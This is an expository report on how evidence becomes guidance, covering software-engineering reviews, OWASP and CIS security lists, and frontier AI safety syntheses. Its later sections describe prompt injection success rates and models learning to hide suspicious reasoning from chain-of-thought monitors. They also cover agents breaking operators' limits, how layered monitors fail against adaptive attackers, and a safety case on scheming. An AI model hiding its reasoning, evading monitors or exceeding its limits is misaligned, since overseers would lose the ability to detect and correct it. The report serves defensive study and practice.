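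false share = (1 − π)α / (π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α)

Here π is the share of tested ideas that work, α is the chance that a useless idea passes the test, and 1 − β is the chance that a useful one does. Suppose a quarter of ideas work and α is the usual 5%. If experiments detect every real effect, 13% of the positive findings are false. If the experiments are so small that they detect only 30% of real effects, a third of the positive findings are false. Journals that prefer positive results make this worse, and Hannay and colleagues saw signs of publication bias in the research on pair programming.

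Academics also find it easier to recruit students than professionals. Budgen and colleagues could link only 5 of the 19 studies in one review of pair programming to industry, though missing details may have kept them from identifying others. For test-driven development, both the gain in quality and the loss in productivity were much larger in industrial studies, so a company that relied on the overall average could underestimate both. Studies inside companies often lack random assignment, however, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. Reviewers using GRADE would call evidence from students indirect when it is applied to professionals.

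The results of a programming method also depend on the task and the people using it, whereas a pill contains the same dose whoever prescribes it. Hannay and colleagues found that pairs of programmers were faster than individuals on simple tasks and produced higher-quality work on complex ones, so an average over both kinds of task doesn't describe either accurately. Programmers can't be blinded to whether they have a partner, but a marker can assess the code without knowing who wrote it.

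Software engineering researchers also lack a shared set of outcomes. They can combine different measures of quality by converting them to a standard scale, as the Cochrane team did for Alzheimer's drugs, but a manager can't tell from a "small improvement" on that scale how many fewer bugs customers would encounter. Experiments also tend to measure code soon after it is written, while buyers care about failures over years of use. Kitchenham and colleagues knew of no good early measure of a design's later reliability, so software research has the same problem with surrogate outcomes that medicine had when they misled doctors about heart-rhythm drugs.

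Changing technology is a weaker objection to these two reviews, because two people at a keyboard still work much as they did in 2009. *When to Update Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) examined 20 updated reviews and judged that 14 hadn't needed updating. However, *Anachronic Tertiary Studies in Software Engineering* (Graciano Neto, 2023) found that more than 60% of 34 reviews of reviews were out of date to some degree, partly because of the delay before publication. New studies had appeared in the meantime, but they may not have changed the conclusions.

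Research on AI coding tools ages much faster. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026) reports that the reviews of AI code generation published in 2024 covered 1,724 studies between them, and that there are signs reviews are starting to duplicate one another. Huotala and colleagues put the average time to write a systematic review at 67 weeks. At that pace, a review published in December 2026 would have begun in August 2025, and most of the experiments in it would have tested models that companies have since replaced. Its estimate of how many errors the tools make would be of little use, though a finding about which errors programmers overlook might stay useful longer.

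Academics choose most of the topics for systematic reviews. Budgen and colleagues saw little sign that professional bodies, research agencies or industry had taken an interest in the choice. This can't explain the trouble with pair programming, which managers do ask about, but it leaves large gaps on other topics. Officials in Uruguay had told researchers that evidence on how governments build software was scarce, so Pizard and colleagues screened 984 papers from 2024 for it. They found four relevant papers, none of them among the 608 from leading journals and conferences, and most were short accounts of a single project. The search covered one year and left out journals on digital government, so it shows that a software researcher would come across little of this evidence, though more may exist.

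Finally, nobody has the job of making recommendations. Someone has to decide whether slightly better code is worth the extra hours that pair programming takes, and the answer will differ between a bank's payment system and a prototype that a start-up may soon discard. A medical panel would probably make a conditional recommendation and describe the cases it suits. Kitchenham and colleagues wanted a publicly funded international body like Cochrane, but even Cochrane leaves recommendations to others. Security is an exception, since developers do use the lists that organisations such as OWASP publish.

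### One-page briefings

Cartaxo and colleagues tried to make reviews easier to read by condensing each into an evidence briefing, a single page listing the main findings, the intended readers and a reference to the full paper. Practitioners they surveyed on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, found the briefings clear and relevant but not detailed enough for very specific questions.

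Few people have adopted the briefings, partly because someone has to write each one by hand. Marcelino, Alves and colleagues (2025) therefore built a tool that drafts them with a language model. *Investigating the Use of LLMs for Evidence Briefings Generation in Software Engineering* sets out a plan, published before any results, to test the tool on two topics, including pair programming. Researchers will compare AI and human briefings with the original paper, and practitioners will rate how clear and useful they are, without knowing which is which. Even a good result would show only that people like the briefings, and Ontario's obstetricians liked the advice on caesareans but changed their practice little.

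### Rapid reviews with a company

A more promising approach starts from a team's own problem. Cartaxo and colleagues worked with an innovation institute whose project was late because the customer took a week or two to answer emails. They did a rapid review, which skips some of the usual steps to save time. A full-time researcher agreed the questions with the team, summarised 17 studies in a briefing and presented them at a workshop, all within six days. Two months later the team had adopted some of the suggestions, such as assessing risks at the start.

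In *Using rapid reviews to support software engineering practice*, Pizard, Lezama and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a team that wanted to manage its knowledge better and had no research experience. The team considered the review more reliable than its other sources, and some months later it was using some of the recommendations. A software department at Sandia, an American national laboratory, has gone further by putting a researcher on its own staff. *Seeking Enlightenment* (2024) describes six of the rapid reviews done there, including one on how to get teams to invest in quality.

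The evidence comes from a handful of willing teams with no comparison groups, so nobody can tell whether the customer answered emails sooner. The workshop may also have had more effect than the review. The first team found parts of the printed briefing unclear until the researchers explained them in person. In medicine, active help has also usually changed practice more than printed material alone.

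Pena, Cartaxo and colleagues measured what a review loses by being done quickly in *Comparing the Efficacy of Rapid Review With a Systematic Review* (2025). They answered the questions from an existing rapid review again with a full systematic review.

| | Rapid review | Systematic review |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 days | 14 months |
| Papers to screen | 1,973 | 11,383 |
| Findings | 30 | 30, but not the same ones |

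The rapid review's search found about 78% of the papers in the full review, but the reviewers then wrongly rejected some of them. A team with a late project can't wait 14 months for a full review, so the six-day version is the better choice. A standards body that expects thousands of companies to follow its advice for years should worry more about what the rapid review missed.

### Blogs and other grey literature

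Developers and officials get much of their information from blogs, company reports and question-and-answer sites, which researchers call grey literature. Some reviewers now include this material in their systematic reviews. It covers new tools sooner than journals do, but much of it comes from people who are selling something.

Pizard and colleagues adapted a checklist for judging such sources in their 2026 paper. Its questions include whether the author has experience in the area, whether the source explains its method, and whether the author works for the vendor of a tool being compared. The researchers invited 22 students on a course about evidence to try the checklist on problems from their own jobs. Three did, and they thought it useful overall, but two of them said they wouldn't use it again because it took too long.

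Three people are too few to judge a checklist, but the two who objected had a point. Both had narrow technical problems, such as connecting a program to a database, and a developer can check a blog post's advice on these by trying it. An afternoon's trial won't show whether a design will be secure, or cheap to maintain in five years.

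## OWASP lists and CIS Benchmarks in software security

Short written advice has spread further in security than in any other part of software engineering. Developers use the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious risks in web applications. Administrators who set up servers and office computers use the CIS Benchmarks, which recommend settings for particular products. Volunteers do much of the work on both, and neither starts from a systematic review.

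### How OWASP made its 2025 list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation. The 2025 edition of its list is the eighth.

| Place | Risk | What goes wrong | Place in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken access control | Users can see or change things they shouldn't | 1 |
| 2 | Security misconfiguration | Someone leaves an unsafe setting in place | 5 |
| 3 | Software supply chain failures | A component from outside is flawed or tampered with | 6, as a narrower category |
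| 4 | Cryptographic failures | Encryption is weak or missing | 2 |
| 5 | Injection | The program treats a user's input as a command | 3 |
| 6 | Insecure design | The plan for the software is unsafe, however well programmers carry it out | 4 |
| 7 | Authentication failures | The program doesn't properly check who is logging in | 7 |
| 8 | Software or data integrity failures | The program accepts code or data without verifying it | 8 |
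| 9 | Logging and alerting failures | Nobody notices an attack | 9 |
| 10 | Mishandling of exceptional conditions | An error leaves the system open | New |

The organisers asked companies that test software how many applications they had tested in each year since 2021, and how many of those contained each type of flaw at least once. OWASP (2025) received data on more than 2.8 million applications. An application with 4,000 instances of a flaw counts the same as one with four, because automated tools list every instance while human testers tend to report a flaw once.

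The types of flaw come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a dictionary maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The dictionary had 968 entries, and 589 of them appeared in the data. OWASP's team spent several months sorting them and put 248 into the ten categories, with no more than 40 in any one. They grouped flaws by cause where they could, using labels like "weak encryption" rather than "data exposure", so that developers would know what to fix. OWASP prefers categories to a list of ten individual flaws because some flaws exist only in certain programming languages, and testers often file the same problem under different names.

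The ranking combines how common a flaw is with how easily attackers can exploit it and how much damage they can do. For exploitability and damage, the team averaged the scores in about 175,000 public records of known vulnerabilities. A more common flaw can therefore rank lower. Cryptographic failures, for example, are fourth on the list and misconfiguration is second, although on average 3.80% of tested applications had a cryptographic failure and 3.00% had a misconfiguration.

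OWASP chooses eight of the ten categories from the data. It chooses the other two from a survey of people who build and secure software, because it can take years to turn a newly discovered weakness into a test that works on thousands of applications. Respondents again voted in logging and alerting failures, which OWASP expects will always be underrepresented in test data. They also voted overwhelmingly for supply chain failures as a top concern. That category had the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for exploitability and damage.

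MITRE compiles a rival list, the CWE Top 25, without a survey. According to the *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), MITRE calculated the ranking from 39,080 vulnerability records covering one year. Outsiders can check this calculation more easily than a vote, but it misses any weakness that nobody has recorded.

OWASP's test data have a similar gap. Several of the contributors, such as Veracode and Semgrep, sell testing tools, and a tool finds only the flaws it was built to detect. Their customers' software also isn't a random sample of all software. OWASP admits that its results are largely limited to what the industry can test automatically, and says it runs the survey for this reason. The survey helps, but the people who answer it may overlook the same flaws as the testers or vote for whatever has been in the news.

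The project's co-lead Brian Glas says OWASP updates the list only every three or four years, to give the industry a stable baseline (Kapernikov). OWASP had planned to release the latest edition in the first half of 2025, according to Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained* (2025), but was still inviting comments on a draft in November.

### One CIS recommendation

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) published its first benchmark in 2000 and now has more than 100. They cover operating systems, databases, phones, cloud services and other products, and each applies to a named product and version.

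A group of volunteers first agrees on the scope of a benchmark and writes a draft. CIS then invites anyone interested to test the settings and object to them, and the group argues over each disputed point in an online thread until it reaches consensus. According to CIS, a final review of about two weeks precedes publication. More than 12,000 people take part across all the benchmarks, including employees of the companies whose products the benchmarks cover.

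CIS gives a recommendation from its first benchmark for Windows 11 as an example:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Set the minimum password length to 14 or more characters |
| Rationale | Attackers try common words, or every possible combination of characters |
| Impact | People may write down very long passwords or lock themselves out by mistyping them |
| Audit | Open the password policy menu and confirm the value |
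| Remedy | Set the value to 14 or more in the same menu |

The rationale is sound but incomplete. If an attacker has to try every combination, 14 random lower-case letters give about 300,000 times as many possibilities as eight random letters and digits in mixed case. But the recommendation includes no estimate of how many break-ins the setting prevents, or how many people will write down their passwords because of it. Cardiologists would label advice like this level C, for expert opinion.

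For many settings, expert opinion is probably enough. Switching off a service that nobody uses removes one way to attack the computer, and an administrator can find out within a day whether anything has stopped working. Settings that depend on how people behave are harder to judge by reasoning alone. For years, companies made staff change their passwords every few months. The US standards agency NIST advised against the practice in 2017 because people had responded by choosing weaker passwords.

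### Scanners that check the settings

Some benchmarks run to more than 1,000 pages, so few administrators could apply one by hand. CIS therefore also publishes most of them in a form that software can read. Its scanner, CIS-CAT, checks a computer's settings against the benchmark and reports how well they comply. A free version covers a few products, and paying members get more than 80 benchmarks. CIS also gives members scripts that correct the failed settings, and it sells cloud systems with the recommended settings already in place.

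A script can apply a CIS Benchmark setting to every computer in a company without asking each user. Medicine has nothing quite like this. A prompt in a patient's record has only a modest effect, because the doctor still has to read it and agree. The script makes compliance much easier, but it also applies any mistake in the benchmark to every computer. The hospital that blocked prescriptions of an antibiotic with warfarin had a similar problem.

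CIS guards against settings that break systems mainly through the impact section and the volunteers who test each draft. The password recommendation also tells organisations to adjust the value to their own needs, which makes it rather like a conditional recommendation in medicine. But a scanner looking for 14 characters will fail a company that chose 12 for good reasons, unless someone changes the rule. It will also pass a computer whose user has chosen "password123456", which is 14 characters long but would be among an attacker's first guesses.

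### Why companies use them

The Top 10 is short enough to read in an afternoon, and each CIS recommendation specifies exactly what an administrator should change. Many companies also have little choice about using them. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, refers to the CIS Benchmarks as a recognised standard, as does FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. For cloud computing, the Defense Department accepts them as an alternative to its own configuration guides. *OWASP Top Ten 2025*, by the web security company Reflectiz, describes the Top 10 as a common baseline for audits that also influences procurement and supplier questionnaires.

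Official bodies also pass the advice on. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, published a summary of the new Top 10 within days of the draft's release (*OWASP Top 10 2025 Highlights Supply Chain Risks and Misconfiguration of Systems*, 2025).

These facts show that the advice reaches people and that auditors ask about it, but not how many companies follow it or whether those that do suffer fewer breaches. OWASP's account of the 2025 edition reports how often testers find each flaw, and CIS's account of the benchmarks lists the rules that cite them, but neither compares breaches between organisations that follow the advice and those that don't. A simple comparison would have the same weakness as the UpToDate studies, because companies that apply a benchmark probably also have more security staff.

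A large company could run a fairer test by applying a disputed setting to half of its offices, chosen at random, and counting compromised accounts, lockouts and help desk calls in both halves. Serious breaches are too rare for one company to learn much about them this way, but lockouts and stolen passwords are common enough to count.

If a particular flaw became less common, that wouldn't prove that the Top 10 works either. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by a security tester, points out that most developers now build on frameworks that prevent some kinds of injection so well that a programmer almost has to try to introduce them. OWASP likewise thinks that standard login frameworks have reduced authentication failures. The list may have encouraged the people who write frameworks to fix these problems, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

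NVISO also complains that the categories have become too broad to act on. The first editions listed vulnerabilities that needed immediate repair, while half of today's categories cover more than 30 types of flaw each. A developer can't fix "insecure design" with a single repair. OWASP replies that the Top 10 is primarily meant to raise awareness. That description is fair, but it doesn't match how auditors use the document. A company that tests only for the Top 10 can pass an audit while ignoring nearly three-quarters of the flaws in MITRE's dictionary.

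Company influence is a worry for both organisations, though neither depends on a single firm as the sepsis guidelines depended on Eli Lilly. A manufacturer's engineers know its products' settings better than anyone, but they have a reason to defend the defaults. CIS's *Now Enlisting IT Experts* contrasts its independent guidance with benchmarks that vendors control. Open discussion makes it harder for one company to get its way, but CIS's account of the process does not include the medical rule that people with a conflict of interest should not decide the recommendation.

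### The list for language models

In 2023 OWASP began a separate Top 10 for applications built on large language models. It has revised this list more often than the one for web applications, with new editions in November 2024 (labelled 2025) and August 2026.

Until 2026 the ranking was based on practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by type of risk. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The organisers didn't want one unusual year of data to override the practitioners' experience.

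The vote and the incidents sometimes disagreed, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes.

| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 place | 2026 place | Vote and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads makes it behave in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
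| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | A wrong answer leads to a wrong decision or action | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

The weights can change the ranking when the two sources conflict. In an invented example, prompt injection scores 95 out of 100 in the vote and 20 on incidents, while misinformation scores 30 and 90. Prompt injection leads by 76 to 45 if the vote gets three-quarters of the weight, but misinformation leads by 60 to 57.5 if the weights are equal.

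OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so few successful attacks reach a public database (Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This may be right, but a low count could also mean that attacks are rare, that victims don't notice them, or that classifiers filed them under their results, such as leaked data, rather than as injection. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, adds to the doubt by saying that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, any successful defence must come mostly from the software around the model.

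The incident data also can't show what share of language-model applications had each failure, because nobody knows how many applications the 6,639 incidents came from. OWASP can calculate that share for its web list because it knows how many applications its contributors tested. Misinformation may appear often in the incident data because it is the most common failure, or because the public can easily spot and report wrong answers. The organisers were probably right to give the incidents less weight for now, though a weight of a quarter is only a reasonable guess.

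The list's central advice is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. An application that only summarises documents, for example, shouldn't be able to delete them. Larry Maccherone, a software executive quoted by ReversingLabs, agrees in principle but fears that companies will simply add more approval steps. He thinks an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair its own faults, and would put more effort into detecting failures quickly. His objection is strongest for mistakes that are easy to undo, because fast detection is little help after an agent has sent confidential files to a stranger.

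Wilson works for Exabeam, a security company, and the project's sponsors include other security companies. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which runs the list, published their endorsements in its press release. These companies gain from any list that makes AI look risky. Still, much of the advice costs little to follow, since a developer can remove a permission without buying anything.

### The list for AI agents

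In December 2025 the same project published a Top 10 for agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. It covers risks such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goals, an agent misusing a legitimate tool, and one agent's error spreading to others. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), more than 100 people contributed, and a board that included members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the result.

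The evidence behind this ranking is thinner. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes it as based on both real incidents and expert views, but doesn't give their weights. The article that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes the risks as "not theoretical" but names an actual case for only six of the ten. A single case proves that a risk can occur but doesn't show whether it occurs more often than the next one on the list, so the order is mostly expert judgement.

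That was still a sensible way to start, because companies were already deploying agents and developers would have had no advice during the several years it would take to collect good incident data. A short list of plausible failures is useful even if the fourth item should be seventh, provided nobody treats the order as a measurement.

Evidence of use is mostly indirect. The language-model list was downloaded 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, but downloads don't show whether applications became safer. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon refer to the project's earlier documents on agents, though this doesn't show that they follow the Top 10. OWASP's longer guide, the 384-page *AI Exchange*, may have more influence on regulation. Its organisers credit it with shaping an international standard on AI security and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act.

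Developers who want to follow the agent list still have to work out what to build. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, translates each risk into controls and warning signs. In September 2026 the project also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help software enforce limits on an agent while it runs. If developers adopt the standard, the agent list could gain something like the scanners and scripts that made the CIS Benchmarks easy to apply.

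## Existing summaries of AI safety practice for frontier developers

OWASP's lists are for people who build applications with language models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can consult other summaries, but most of these are written for governments or researchers. The few that give engineers instructions are recent, and it is unclear how closely companies follow them.

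### Reports for governments

The largest synthesis is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Governments started the series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, leads a team of more than 30 writers. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to comment on the draft. The secretariat comes from Mila, a Montreal research institute, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed the report, but the writers decided what went into it.

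The report is for policymakers, who face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it is like a medical review that never went to a guideline panel.

A shorter companion from November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), has more about developers' own work. It summarises a year of research on technical safeguards and reports, for example, that attackers who get ten tries at a prompt injection succeed about half the time. If every try has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 7%, and an attacker with 100 tries is almost certain to succeed. An engineer might decide from this to block accounts after a few failed attacks, but has to work that out alone.

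The update puts an asterisk next to every source that an AI company published and every preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. This helps readers see which findings come from companies with a stake in them. But Bengio and colleagues don't explain how they searched for studies, and they express doubt in words instead of using a scale like GRADE's. For instance, they write that removing harmful material from training data can "show promise", which could describe one small experiment or several large ones.

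Some of the content also ages quickly. In February 2026, the main report said that AI agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) was describing rapid progress "in recent months" that had outpaced several risk management practices. A yearly report can't keep up with that, which is presumably why the updates were added.

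Governments now have a second synthesis. A United Nations scientific panel released a preliminary report in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs that panel, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reports would be.

### Company practices and published policies

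The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, writes about its members' methods. Its *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that members use or are researching against weapons development, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, and the known limitations of those safeguards. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests for dangerous capabilities and offers a "snapshot of current practices" across the field. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) draws on discussions with the Forum's own experts and with biosecurity specialists.

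These reports have the advantage that the Forum's members run the safeguards they describe. But a common practice can be wrong, as when doctors routinely prescribed hormones to protect the heart. An industry body also has little reason to publicise its members' failures, although the mitigations report does discuss limitations.

In November the Forum proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The scale would grade them on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the technique works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Security teams already rate ordinary software flaws in a similar way. If companies adopt the scale, reviewers will be able to compare results from different models more easily. Bengio and colleagues identify the lack of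 shared measures as one of the main problems.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares companies' published policies for managing severe risks. Twenty companies had agreed to publish such a policy, and twelve had done so by December 2025. The paper compares elements such as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra precautions. A company writing its first policy can see how others handled each element, but learns little about which version works best.

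*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The "best among peers" column below shows what a company would score if it copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

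| Area | Median company | Best among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, which members of the same organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop. Stelling and colleagues also scored written commitments, so a company that does more than it promises would score lower than its practice deserves. The gap between the two columns is more informative than either column alone, because it shows that companies could triple the median score by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

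A better summary of good practice may not change what companies do, since their policies are already public and METR has compared them since August 2024. Ontario's obstetricians knew and agreed with the advice on caesareans but changed their practice little. Companies may likewise know what their competitors have promised and prefer to avoid firm commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

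### Codes and official guidance

Laws have given some of these policies more force. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The threat of fines could discourage companies from making precise promises, since vague ones are harder to break.

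Of the documents available to frontier developers, the code most closely resembles NICE's binding guidance. It still leaves much of the engineering to the company, which has to write the framework and choose safeguards that satisfy it. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge whether the code and similar rules would be carried out properly or make AI safer.

American agencies have written more directly for engineers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence". The document covers near misses and incidents in which an agent breaks through its operator's limits without being told to. Its practices build on established cybersecurity guidance and range from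 preparation and detection to recovery and reporting.

This is useful advice, and some of it is almost as concrete as a CIS Benchmark. It recommends that engineers give an agent access only to what its task requires, discard computing environments after one use, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the security settings. The evidence for it is mostly experience with ordinary computer security. Some of that experience transfers easily. For example, an agent can't misuse a password it never receives. But a team relying on a control designed for human intruders would still have to test whether it works on a model with inside knowledge of the system.

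AISI plans to develop best practice with companies and says this could later inform formal standards, but it does not intend to impose requirements. It already publishes a playbook for people who build tests of AI models, from single researchers to whole organisations. Readers can adopt its parts separately, and some come with open-source code. In the United States, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors will need something to check companies against, and lists with definite answers have an advantage there, as the CIS Benchmarks had with auditors of card payments.

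### Summaries by and for researchers

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) is part of a yearly series that maps what safety researchers are working on. Each entry explains why a line of research might reduce risk, what kind of approach it is, and who works on it. A new researcher can use it to find a topic or a colleague. It resembles an evidence gap map more than a guideline. An entry with many names shows that a topic is popular, but not that the method works.

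An Oxford report on open problems in risk management has a similar use, because it points researchers to unanswered questions, but an engineer with a model to release next month mainly needs answers that already exist. Alignment researchers are also planning a journal. Its peer review could catch weak studies before companies rely on them, but a journal publishes studies one at a time, and medicine had thousands of journals before anyone combined the trials of steroids for premature babies.

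Two newer documents are closer to a practitioner synthesis, a summary for the people who do the work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, released *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* in August 2026. It covers five practices: filtering training data, further training to make a model safer, monitoring, controlling who has access, and testing before release. For each practice, the researchers describe how developers carry it out, how good the evidence is and what its limits are. They consider misuse by people outside governments, so a developer worried about a model that misbehaves by itself needs other sources.

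In the second, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) offer guidance on writing and implementing model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. They wrote it because they found "little independent guidance", even though companies around the world were already publishing these documents.

### What an engineer can learn about monitoring

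Suppose an engineer has to build a monitor, a program that watches an AI agent and raises the alarm if the agent does something dangerous. Three of these documents deal with monitors, each in a different way.

| Source | What it offers the engineer | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, update | Five things to monitor: hardware, inputs, internal activity, the model's written reasoning, and outputs | No error rates for monitors, and no advice on which to build first |
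| NIST, NSA and CISA | Limit the agent's network access to a strict list of approved connections where possible, send all the network traffic it needs through a monitored gateway, and build a fast way to stop it | Severity scores for incidents are left to future work |
| *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* | The reasoning behind layered monitors, and the names of people who study them | The entry describes a research programme, with no procedure to follow |

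The update contains one finding that an engineer could turn into a rule. If developers train a model using what a monitor sees in its written reasoning, the model may learn to hide suspicious thoughts while still misbehaving. Bengio and colleagues report this but leave developers to decide what to do about it. A guideline panel could recommend keeping such monitors out of training and state how strong the recommendation is.

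The American practices are the most specific of the three. They also cover the response to an alarm, which companies should plan in advance for particular situations and rehearse. But the agencies say the practices that apply may depend on how severe an incident is, so a company without an agreed severity score has to judge the severity itself.

The hardest decision is how sensitive to make the monitor. In an invented example, a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A sensitive monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless actions, so staff have about 10,000 false alarms to check. A less sensitive one flags only 0.1% of the harmless actions, or about 1,000, but catches seven of the ten. The company has to decide whether catching two more dangerous actions is worth checking 9,000 more false alarms. Medical panels make the same kind of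 choice when they set the smallest benefit that matters, though they can at least start from measured effects.

Adding monitors helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Three monitors that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in 1,000 if their failures were unrelated. The failures are related when an attacker designs an attack to break each layer in turn, as attackers did in research the update cites. Engineers need to know how the whole set performs against attackers who have studied it.

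### Whether developers want more guidance

The most direct evidence comes from developers who build on other companies' models. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of them, surveyed 86 and examined 874 reported AI incidents for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. The developers knew a lot about what could go wrong but often did little about it when choosing a model. Some tested thoroughly, while one described checking safety with a few questions picked at random. Another had to follow a rule against "untrusted" software libraries and found that nobody had defined the term.

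Gao and colleagues attribute much of this variation to a lack of concrete guidelines, and want policymakers to provide checklists that change as the methods do. Their survey only moderately supports the idea. Although 79% of respondents agreed that unclear policies were a problem, it ranked ninth out of eleven by average score. Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied for first. A checklist might save a small team some time, but the team still can't find out what was in a model's training data if the company that trained it won't say.

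These developers also differ from those at frontier companies, who have safety specialists and know far more about their own models, so reviewers using GRADE would mark the evidence down for indirectness. The incidents are also indirect evidence. About half involved unreliable models, such as a self-driving system that ran red lights. All the incidents came from public reports, which would seldom include a problem inside a laboratory.

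The signs that frontier developers need summaries of safety practice come mainly from official bodies. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists new resources for model developers among the ideas that came out of the workshop. A workshop on incidents attracts people who think the subject needs more work, so this is weak evidence of what engineers would use.

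### The case against an outside summary

Frontier developers could reasonably argue that they have the best evidence. They can inspect their models' internals, see real attacks every day and run tests that outsiders can't afford. Anthropic's researchers, for example, tested one set of filters against thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards because their own tests couldn't rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. An outside reviewer who waited for published studies would have been months behind the developers.

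The argument is weaker for smaller developers. One of the people Gao and colleagues interviewed worked at a small company with a limited budget, and another worked at a company with no safety specialist. Such companies can't repeat the large laboratories' tests and would benefit from a reliable account of the results.

Even a large company sees mainly its own results. If three companies each try a safeguard, find that it fails and say nothing, a fourth may spend months on it. Drug companies knew more than anyone about their own antidepressants, yet doctors who read the journals saw almost nothing but successes. An outside summary wouldn't solve this on its own, because it can't include results that companies keep secret. Companies would have to share their failures, or auditors would need permission to report them.

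Companies also have a stake in what their evidence shows, which can affect how well they judge it. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

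*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who each spent about a day a week on that argument for three months. They objected to the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both cases were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that the premise needed a better defence than the short paragraph Google DeepMind gave it.

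The reviewers found this flaw using public information, but could not settle other questions, such as which staff would use the model, what hazards the company had analysed, or whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy. Google DeepMind had clarified its main claim and had a chance to comment on a draft, but had little other contact with them. The company deserves credit for publishing the argument, since nobody could have examined it otherwise.

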